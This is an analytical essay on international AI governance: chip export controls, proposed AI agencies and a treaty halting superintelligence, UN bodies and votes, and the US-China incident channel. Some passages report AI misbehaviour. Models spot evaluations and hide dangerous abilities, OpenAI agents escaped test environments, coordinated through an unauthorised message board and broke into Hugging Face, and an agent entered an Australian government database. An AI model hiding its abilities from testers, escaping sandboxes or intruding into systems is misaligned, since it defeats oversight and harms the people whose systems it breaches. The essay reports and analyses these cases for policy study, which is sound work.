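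The controls show that a few supplier countries can restrict AI development across much of the world without a treaty or a Security Council vote. That power could help an international regime if the United States accepted limits on its own data centres in return for limits on China's. The United States would have to make this offer while China still needed foreign chips. Ansari warns that this period may be short, since chips that let inspectors verify how they are used could take five to eight years to develop and install. The Baruch Plan left the American concession until last, and the Soviet Union chose to catch up rather than accept the plan.

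## Proposals for an international AI agency: what powers it would have

Some proposals for an international AI agency would still use chip controls to apply pressure but give countries other than the United States a say in them. Others would give the agency scientific or advisory work but no enforcement powers.

The table matches the seven types of institution in the Institute for Law & AI's review, in which Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos covered 49 proposals, to four designs. These are an agency with inspectors, a scheme to certify governments, a halt on superintelligence, and the advice a UN advisory body gave in 2024.

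| What the institution does | Existing example | Proposal for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Builds scientific agreement | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | UN advisory body |
| Builds political agreement and sets norms | G7 | UN advisory body |
| Coordinates policy and regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | Certifying governments |
| Enforces standards or restrictions | OPCW | Agency with inspectors, halt on superintelligence |
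| Stabilises and responds to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | Not central to any of the four |
| Runs joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Not central to any of the four |
| Distributes benefits or access | Gavi, which supplies vaccines | Agency with inspectors, UN advisory body |

### An agency with inspectors and a chip embargo

Haydn Belfield's proposal copies the nuclear system most closely. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes an International AI Agency that would write safety standards, monitor compliance and spread the benefits of AI. A treaty called the Secure Chips Agreement would support the agency.

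The agency would grow out of the government institutes that already test frontier models. They would first agree on testing methods, then turn these into standards, and only later try out audits of the largest data centres. Auditors could do much of the monitoring remotely by sending a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, though the challenge would not reveal what the chip was computing. Inspectors could then visit a few racks to check for tampering.

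Under the Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large numbers of the best AI chips to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. Belfield expects this to work because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile for long. A state that returned to compliance could buy chips again.

Belfield sets no voting rule for the agency, so it is unclear who would declare a state in breach. He expects China to stay out, partly because it objects to the export controls and partly because American allies fear espionage. China would then face much the same embargo as it does now, but could escape it by accepting inspection. If the United States broke the rules, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan would have to cut off the country that designs most of the chips and that they rely on for their defence, which seems very unlikely.

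### Certifying governments instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose an International AI Organization that would certify governments by checking whether their laws met a common standard and whether their regulators could enforce them. Each member's own regulator would license companies, large data centres and the training of powerful models. Trager and colleagues suggest that licensing might start at, for example, 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a model and 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre.

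This arrangement would keep foreign inspectors out of the leading companies. Trager and colleagues worry that anyone with enough access to judge a frontier model's safety would also learn how to build one. A small country without a capable regulator could ask the organisation to monitor its companies directly.

As a penalty, members would stop importing AI-reliant products from uncertified countries, and could stop selling those countries chips. Aviation already works somewhat like this, since the United States can bar the airlines of a country that does not meet international safety standards. In the strongest version, a country could keep its own certificate only if it wrote the trade restrictions into its law. Members would then punish a violator by default, and anyone who wanted to spare it would have to get the rules changed. The snapback clause on Iran similarly made sanctions the default.

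The import ban would have the same problem as the ozone treaty's abandoned ban on goods made with CFCs, because a car designed using an unlicensed model looks like any other car. Restrictions on chips and online AI services would be more practical.

Trager and colleagues do not settle on a voting rule. They suggest reserving board seats for the leading AI states, as the IAEA does for countries advanced in nuclear technology, and mention weighted votes and consensus as other ways to keep powerful states involved. They are unsure whether the organisation should belong to the UN. The five permanent members of the Security Council shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others, but their interests in AI regulation diverge more.

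If the United States or China lost its certificate, the other members would have to give up a large part of their trade in AI. Trager and colleagues accept that if a key state left, others could follow, leaving a weaker agreement or none. Military and intelligence projects would be exempt, so a government could also escape the rules by moving a laboratory into its defence ministry.

### A halt run by Washington and Beijing

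The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wants to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every mental task. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds such a system with present methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by four MIRI researchers, contains a draft treaty for a halt that might last decades.

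The treaty would set two limits on training:

- Above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, it would ban training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a developer would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.

The upper limit is about a third of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, so frontier training would end, though people could keep using existing models.

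Members would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to a declared site. At full rated speed, 16 of these chips perform about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. To reach the upper limit they would need

10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>) ≈ 6.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or two years. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, however, three years later the same 16 chips could match that model's ability in 27 days. The draft therefore also restricts research into more efficient training and better AI chips. Officials would interview researchers and keep track of where they worked. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at around 5,000, perhaps few enough to follow, but they admit that a small group using ordinary computers could escape notice.

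An Executive Council, made up at first of only the United States and China, would run the agreement, and both countries would have to consent to every decision to act. This would also give them power over other members. For example, a Brazilian university that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector.

The draft borrows challenge inspections from the chemical weapons treaty, under which an inspection goes ahead unless enough states object. Under the draft, an inspection would need the approval of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own sites. To make up for this, each would rely on its own intelligence services, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers.

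The Council could order a violator to hand over chips or call for sanctions, but only if both countries agreed. The draft also lets any member with credible evidence act alone as a last resort, by sabotaging, seizing or bombing the equipment. Other members would promise not to treat such action as aggression. Countries that never joined could also be targets. Scher and colleagues justify this as self-defence, but the UN Charter allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and many governments would reject the claim that a training run counts as one.

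If the United States or China broke the agreement, the main threat would therefore be an attack by the other. Hatz describes a related proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, in which fear of sabotage against AI infrastructure would deter states from seeking dominance. That might work if each side believed the other would carry out the sabotage. But the best-known strikes on nuclear sites, in Iraq in 1981, Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, hit countries that had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

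The draft avoids one fault of the Baruch Plan, because both leading countries would stop at the same time. The United States would still give up more, since it is ahead, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead as a drawback. They accept that no government is ready to sign, and suggest starting with measures to build confidence.

### Why the UN's advisers stopped short of an agency

In September 2024 the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General, published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*. The group considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It proposed a scientific panel, a regular dialogue between governments, help for poorer countries and a small AI office in the UN secretariat. It added that governments might need an institution with verification and enforcement powers if the risks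 became more serious and more concentrated.

None of the bodies it recommended could inspect a data centre or punish anyone. The recommendations would impose no binding rules on the United States or China, which presumably made the advice easier for both countries to accept.

One good argument for waiting was that an inspectorate needs an agreed standard to check against. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) suggests that such a standard is still far off. The twenty jurisdictions regulate similar subjects in similar terms but differ in nearly everything else. Seventeen define the general-purpose models they regulate, and fifteen of those rely on a written description or on the type of content a model produces. Only the European Union and South Korea define them by a property of the model itself and add a numerical threshold. Because the definitions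 differ, an inspector applying these laws would check different models in different countries.

| | Agency with inspectors | Certifying governments | Halt on superintelligence | UN advisory body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the rules | Members, by an unspecified vote | A board, perhaps with seats for leading AI states | United States and China, each with a veto | Each government for itself |
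| Who inspects | The agency | National regulators, checked by the organisation | American and Chinese inspectors | Nobody |
| Who punishes | Members, by withholding chips | Members, by restricting trade | The Council, or any member acting alone | Nobody |
| Who is exempt | In practice, the United States | Military AI and, in practice, the largest markets | Nobody on paper, but the Council members can block action against themselves | Everyone |
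| Where work could go | Countries that make or smuggle their own chips | Military laboratories and uncertified countries | Small hidden clusters | Anywhere |

### Can an inspector judge what a model is able to do?

Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without knowing more physics than the plant's operators. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that AI inspectors would not have this advantage, because judging a model's abilities may take as much skill as the model has. Tests can reveal dangerous abilities, but a model that shows none in testing may still have them.

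Suppose a model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, but only in answer to one phrasing in a thousand. If an inspector tries 500 phrasings at random, the chance of missing the problem is

0.999<sup>500</sup> ≈ 0.61

or 61 per cent. If the model also recognises four-fifths of the tests as tests and refuses to answer those, only 100 attempts count, and the chance of missing the problem rises to about 90 per cent. Models can already do something like this. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected that they were being evaluated with up to 80 per cent accuracy.

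Disclosure would not solve the problem, because an inspector with a frontier model's weights and training records would still be unable to work out reliably what the model would do. Rost contrasts frontier models with software that American courts use to predict whether offenders will commit further crimes. The software's maker keeps the method secret for commercial reasons, but any competent statistician could check it if a court ordered its release.

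The contrast with nuclear inspection is slightly overstated, since the IAEA also could not prove that Iraq had no secret plants. But its inspectors know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, and nobody can name an equivalent quantity for a dangerous AI ability.

Belfield suggests requiring the developer to argue, with evidence, that a training run is safe enough, much as the operator of a nuclear power station must. This would use the developer's knowledge of its own model, but the inspector would still have to judge the argument.

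### Counting chips instead

An international agency could inspect chips more easily than models' abilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they propose limiting compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Belfield and his co-authors estimate that roughly one in 400,000 chips is among the most advanced AI chips, so inspectors could ignore phones and laptops. Belfield thinks a chip register could start with reports from six companies, including Nvidia and TSMC.

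Inspectors would not need to check every chip. Suppose a country registers 100,000 and secretly diverts 5,000, or 5 per cent. If inspectors ask to see 60 at random, the chance that all 60 are in place is

0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.05

so they would discover the diversion about 95 per cent of the time. Some of the checking could be done by timing signals. If a chip returns a coded reply within five thousandths of a second, it must be within 750 kilometres of the sender, since no signal travels faster than light.

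Random checks are much less likely to catch small diversions. If the same country diverted only 16 chips, 60 checks would catch it about 1 per cent of the time. Satellites would be unlikely to help, since 16 H100s and their servers draw only about 20 kilowatts. Trager and colleagues' example of 1,000 chips is therefore far easier to police than MIRI's limit of 16, although one hidden cluster of 16 would also do less harm.

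A sample from a register also cannot include unregistered chips. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding chips, so they want intelligence agencies and police to search for existing chips as well as track new ones. The search would be slow and intrusive, and neither side could be sure when it was finished.

Inspectors would also need to know what the chips were doing. The technology for telling permitted from forbidden work remotely is immature, so MIRI's draft would at first give inspectors continuous physical access. It allows less intrusive checks at military and intelligence data centres. Neither government would probably sign without that exception, but one that wanted to cheat could use it to hide a forbidden project.

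Limits on training do little once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because running a copy takes far fewer chips than training it. Scher and colleagues accept that an agreement would then have to control how people use models, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. This is one of their main reasons for wanting to stop development early.

### One body or several?

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) looked to older international regimes. A central body carries more political weight, and it spares governments, especially poor ones, the cost of sending delegates to many separate forums. If well designed, it can also stop countries from taking each dispute to whichever forum suits them. But it may be slow and hard to change, and it may have to weaken its rules to attract members. World trade talks became much slower as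 they grew. A round among 23 countries in 1947 took about seven months, while one among 123 countries lasted from 1986 to 1994, although it also covered far more subjects. They concluded that a well-designed central body could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several.

Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, expected AI governance to develop as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. AI raises such varied problems that one organisation would struggle to cover them all. For example, talks on military AI need generals and arms-control experts, while technical standards need engineers from companies. Overlap also means that a veto in one institution need not stop work in another. However, it lets strong states choose the forum where they expect the least resistance.

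Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, argue that governments should start building an international AI agency now. The agency would gather evidence, support common standards for safety tests and incident reports, and help governments build up their regulators, but it would not license every model. Chesterman and Hall were both involved in the UN advisory body that had held back from recommending such an agency. They were responding to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had proposed an American-led forum without mentioning the UN.

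A coalition of willing states could begin without the United States and China. Chesterman and Hall suggest Britain, France, Germany, India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states, among others. They consider the two great powers indispensable in the long run but do not want them to delay the start. They see the main conflict as one between governments and private companies, which every state faces, whatever its alliances.

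The coalition could do much of this work, but it would have trouble getting access to the most capable models, which are mostly American or Chinese. Rost points out that Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models only when companies allow it and cannot block a release. A group of countries with large markets could do better by requiring an independent test before a company sells its model to their citizens. That would put pressure on American companies without Washington's consent, but it would not cover a model that a company or an army kept for its own use.

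Several overlapping bodies seem good enough for research, testing methods and help to poorer countries, because a government that gets bad advice from one can turn to another. A worldwide limit on AI training, however, would need a single chip register, or several that shared all their records, because a developer could exploit any gap between separate registers. The United States and China would also have to open their data centres to inspection.

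## AI at the United Nations: what the United States, China and Russia accept and refuse

The UN's advisers stopped short of recommending an AI agency in 2024, but governments acted on two of their milder proposals. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote, creating a scientific panel on AI and a forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Neither can make rules, inspect a data centre or punish anyone, and both are limited to non-military AI. China and Russia support them. The United States takes part in the talks but has opposed the panel.

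### The panel and the Dialogue

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, with no more than two from any country. They serve for three years and do not represent their governments. They review existing research and report once a year. The reports must be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it, a restriction that also applies to the UN's climate panel.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises the panel's first report, from July 2026. According to the report, the software tasks that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in many steps by themselves) can handle are doubling in size every four to seven months, and reliable ways of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel warned that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

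The panel's chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, gave no policy advice because they thought it would politicise the evidence. But Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued in Tech Policy Press that the report did not establish the panel's independence.

The panel can also respond to events between its yearly reports. In September 2026 it described how a group of OpenAI agents had escaped their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) cites this account. The panel has no right to demand records, so it presumably depends on what companies choose to disclose.

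The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It brought governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners, who had sent in more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put "capacity-building" (help with skills, equipment and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first. Many poorer countries have little AI to restrain and want more of it, so a forum where every state has an equal voice may favour wider access over limits.

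The Dialogue is due to meet once more, in New York in May 2027, and has no mandate after that. According to Tanner and colleagues, experts and officials disagreed about the value of the Geneva session when they discussed it later in the month it was held. Some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance, while others found the talks too abstract.

### The American position

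Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Security Council debate on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance" of AI (United Nations, *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, 2025). He wanted independent nations to cooperate without a bureaucracy above them. The Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, an approving commentary, interpreted this to mean that the UN would never dictate American AI policy.

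In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel's members by 117 votes to 2. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, and most American allies voted in favour. An American diplomat called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. This was a strong reaction to a body that only summarises research, but Washington seems to have worried about what the panel might lead to.

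President Trump was blunter at the General Assembly on 22 September 2026. He called proposals for international control of AI a "globalist scheme" and said his country "totally rejects" them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). According to Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026), he refused to stifle something he expected to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and he compared people who fear AI to those who had warned about global warming. Earlier that month he had called the existential threat from AI a "hoax".

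The next day France, which held the Security Council's presidency, chaired the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes expertise in cyber, biological and chemical attacks easier to obtain. On the same day Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

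The heads of two American companies asked the Council for much of what Trump had just refused. According to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "labs in San Francisco alone" could not make the most important decisions. He wanted common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, and fast incident reporting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways for states to test frontier models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports both requests.

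Their companies may have commercial reasons too. A leading producer that expects regulation has reason to want the same rules for its foreign competitors, as DuPont had in the 1980s. But Amodei had also asked AI companies that month to slow the improvement of their models, which would go against his own company's commercial interests.

Kratsios replied that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or restrict it through new global structures, according to RT (2026), the Russian state broadcaster. He said the United States was taking its own steps to develop AI safely and was committed to diplomacy. But he warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

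The United States also avoids compulsory controls at home. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to certain models before release, but rules out any licensing requirement. The United States is therefore very unlikely to let an international body license its companies.

The United States objects to bodies that might gain authority over it, but it does cooperate with other countries on terms it has largely set. It leads Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of chips and minerals, whose declaration is non-binding. By the end of June 2026, it had 24 signatories, including the European Union.

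Opponents of a single world regulator have always argued that it could be slow or captured, and that fear is reasonable. It is a weaker reason to refuse Amodei's narrowest proposal, a rule against using AI to make biological weapons. The United States has already promised never to make such weapons, and the rule would not hurt its economy. Testing by foreign governments would be a larger concession, because the testers might learn how the best models work.

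### China and the Shanghai organisation

China wants the UN to have the central role in AI governance. At the Council meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against "digital hegemony" and called AI "a shared asset for all humanity", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). China also asked for more cooperation on open-source AI and said technology companies should submit to public oversight. The complaint about hegemony presumably refers in part to American chip controls, which would be harder to justify if AI were treated as a shared asset.

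China gives up little by supporting the existing UN bodies, because they cannot enter a Chinese data centre either. Before the Assembly opened, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures, but neither China nor the United States joined them. China is friendlier to the UN than the United States is, but there is no sign yet that it would accept foreign inspectors.

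China has also been building its own institution. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and President Xi Jinping promoted it at a Pacific summit that autumn. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish it in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, provisionally headquartered in Shanghai, and their description does not suggest a regulator with inspectors and penalties.

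For many governments the main attraction is probably access to Chinese models, training and equipment. A country that cannot buy many advanced American chips, or cannot afford them, has good reason to join. Its influence will depend on the organisation's voting rules and budget, and on whether China, which proposed the organisation and expects to host it, uses the kind of informal control that Randall Stone described.

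A second organisation also gives China an alternative if the UN becomes less useful, much as Pax Silica does for the United States. Klein and Patrick expected this choice of forum. Countries can belong to both groups, so the world has not split into two camps, but neither leading power needs the UN to work with its partners.

### Russia's draft and the vote of November 2026

The General Assembly used to agree on AI. In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a resolution, and each supported the other's.

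| Date | What was before the Assembly | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | American text on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | Chinese text on helping poorer countries develop AI | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | The scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Appointment of the panel's members | 117 to 2, with 2 abstentions |
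| November 2026 | Russian text on AI governance, in committee | 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions |

The last of these was a draft that Russia brought to the Second Committee, where all UN members discuss economic questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). The draft supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, the Russian legal news agency RAPSI (2026) reported. It also affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on AI and development, calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and leaves out military uses.

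EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports 47 abstentions, citing a UN press release, and dates the vote to 25 November. Russian reports give 42 abstentions. The UN's figure looks more likely because it brings the total to 183 votes, the same as in the committee's vote on sand and dust storms. Delegates must have voted on the 24th local time, since Kommersant published the result at 04:42 GMT on the 25th, when it was still late evening on the 24th in New York. By either count, only 41 per cent of UN members voted for the draft.

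Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador, said its supporters wanted to build their digital future without the "diktat" of a few states and corporations. He accused Western governments of using tricks to delay important decisions. According to the state broadcaster Vesti (2026), Russia argues that AI should not be the monopoly of chosen countries or companies. Cuba said that developing countries needed a meaningful role in making the technology and its rules.

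The United States objected that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Most of the other objections were about procedure. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the text departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions had begun. It may have meant the review due in 2027 of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote itself showed there was no consensus.

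Russia denied that it was creating duplicate processes, but some governments that did not oppose the draft also had doubts. Mexico voted for it but asked others to respect the existing mandates of the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for the poorest countries to participate meaningfully in the Dialogue's second session.

The 57 votes against therefore do not measure opposition to the UN bodies. European governments had helped create those bodies and voted for the panel's members in February. They probably also did not want to give Russia a diplomatic success during its war with Ukraine, although none gave that as a reason. Of the large states that voted against, only the United States rejects UN governance of AI in principle.

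Russia also sets limits on its support for the UN. At the September meeting, its representative said that humans must control AI but that each state should decide on the controls, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report (2026). The representative also said that any dialogue should be between governments and work by consensus. Consensus would let any state, including Russia, block an agreement, as states already can in the talks on biological weapons.

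The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December 2026. Approving it would change little in practice, because the resolution would be a recommendation and the panel and the Dialogue already exist.

### What Washington and Beijing accepted from each other

In September 2026, the same month that Trump and Kratsios rejected global governance at the UN, the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for dealing with incidents. The Center on International Cooperation calls this a narrow deal. It creates no independent body and gives neither country a right to inspect the other. American and Chinese officials had already held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those talks did not become regular.

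An incident channel helps most when one country could mistake an accident for an attack. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a Chinese bank. China would see an intrusion from American computers and might suspect the American government. Both sides would benefit if the United States quickly identified the agent and explained how to stop it. The United States would gain nothing by staying silent, so it would report the incident without the threat of a penalty.

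A country has less reason to report an accident that the other is unlikely to notice. If an unreleased model behaves dangerously inside a laboratory, reporting it could reveal how capable the model is and embarrass the government that allowed the work. The states would probably report intrusions their rival had already detected and keep quiet about many others. An international inspectorate would help most in the cases that a channel between the two countries is likely to miss, but neither country has agreed to one.

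The nearest precedent is probably the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. American and Soviet warships had been following each other so closely that some collided. The two governments agreed on signals and safe distances, banned mock attacks on each other's ships and had naval officers review problems every year. The agreement had no outside inspectors. It survived some of the worst years of the Cold War, partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions and could see what the other side's ships did.

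China has sometimes refused to talk to the United States during a crisis. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and China declined. It had also suspended several military talks in August 2022 after a senior American politician visited Taiwan. If China treats the AI channel as another concession it can withdraw during a dispute, the channel could be closed when the two countries most need it.

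### Will agreement have to wait for a crisis?

Chatham House, a research institute in London, argued in March 2026 that international agreement on AI must wait for a crisis. Governments have sometimes acted quickly after one. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union at first told its neighbours nothing. Five months later, governments adopted a treaty requiring states to notify others of nuclear accidents that might affect them. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 led to a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow in June 1963.

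Both agreements were modest. The Chernobyl treaty requires a state to report an accident but not to run its reactors safely, and reporting accidents with nuclear weapons is voluntary. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme led to stronger inspection rules, but these applied mainly to states without nuclear weapons.

A disaster can also make agreement harder. Hiroshima showed how dangerous atomic bombs were, and Stalin responded by speeding up his own programme. Covid-19 killed millions of people, but the members of the World Health Organization needed more than three years of talks to adopt a pandemic agreement in May 2025. By then the United States had announced it was leaving the organisation, and the agreement gives the organisation no power to order national measures such as lockdowns.

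Within about two months of the Hugging Face break-in in 2026, the Security Council had discussed the risk and the United States and China had agreed on their channel, though the break-in may not have caused either step. Neither country accepted binding limits, perhaps because nobody had died and the damage was small. A much worse accident might change that, but governments might also disagree about its cause. If a cyberattack shut down hospitals, for example, each government could suspect the other of ordering it.

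The crisis argument is more convincing about when governments will act than about what they will agree to. It is also a risky basis for policy, because there might be little chance to learn from the first great accident if it were as destructive as Bostrom's engineered pathogen. Chesterman and Hall want to start building an agency before a disaster, partly so that governments have something ready to use.

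### Would a deal between two powers come first?

Several Cold War agreements began with the two strongest states. In July 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain took less than two weeks to negotiate a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. They opened it to all states, and most joined. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to a larger disarmament conference. They left the article on inspection blank because they had not agreed on it. Other governments helped shape the final text, but the superpowers had already settled its basic bargain.

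These examples suggest that a universal treaty limiting AI would need an American-Chinese understanding first. A simple calculation shows why governments might prefer to begin with two. Suppose the United States and China each have a 50 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, and every other UN member has a 99 per cent chance. If the decisions are independent, the chance that the two powers agree is

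0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

or 25 per cent. The chance that all 193 members agree is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.99<sup>191</sup> ≈ 0.037

or less than 4 per cent. Real governments influence each other and change the text to win support, so the difference would be smaller in practice. A majority vote would avoid the problem, but it could not bind a great power that had voted against the limits.

A deal between two powers has drawbacks for other countries. France and China stayed out of the 1963 test ban treaty and kept testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, China until 1980. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let its two main drafters, the United States and the Soviet Union, keep their nuclear weapons. A similar AI treaty might let American and Chinese companies keep their most capable models while other countries accepted inspection. Poorer countries would then have bigger objections than Zambia's complaint about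 money.

The September channel is still a long way from the agreements of the 1960s. By 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union could destroy each other's cities, and each could detect the other's atmospheric tests. The United States now believes it is ahead in AI, and neither side can tell from outside how capable the other's secret models are. A shared account of incidents could build some trust, but the United States would still have a reason to refuse limits, because it wants to keep its lead.

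### What the slower forums can do

Universal bodies have sometimes prepared the way for binding rules. In March 1985, governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which promised research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. It gave negotiators a framework to which they added binding limits two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate treaty in 1992.

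The United States joined the Montreal Protocol but not the Kyoto Protocol, so scientific agreement did not determine what it would accept. The AI panel may be able to persuade governments that a danger is real, but it cannot reduce the benefits that a government seeking to lead expects from frontier AI.

It could still do useful technical work that nobody else is well placed to do. Bengio asked the Security Council for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one. Without a common definition, one country might report every failed safety test and another only deaths. A channel between the United States and China would need much the same definition, and the two governments might find it easier to adopt one written by scientists than to accept each other's.

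In September 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He called for a common framework again on 23 November, but his term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to decide how hard to push for it. Liberia's ambassador supported an active role for the Security Council, arguing that it could not wait for a collapse before organising a defence. But any permanent member could veto a binding Council decision, and the United States has already said it opposes global governance of AI.

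Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, is trying a smaller forum, the G20 group of the largest economies. On 30 November he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (UK Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will lead the G20 in 2027 and hopes to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and the beneficial use of AI.

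The United States, China and Russia all belong to the G20, so Burnham could negotiate with all three there, among far fewer governments than at the UN. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors. All three might accept a sentence about human control, since Russia has already endorsed the idea and the United States says it wants to develop AI safely. Independent checks will be much harder to agree on, because somebody would have to decide who does the checking and what happens to a country that refuses. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so a long negotiation could also delay rules in Britain.
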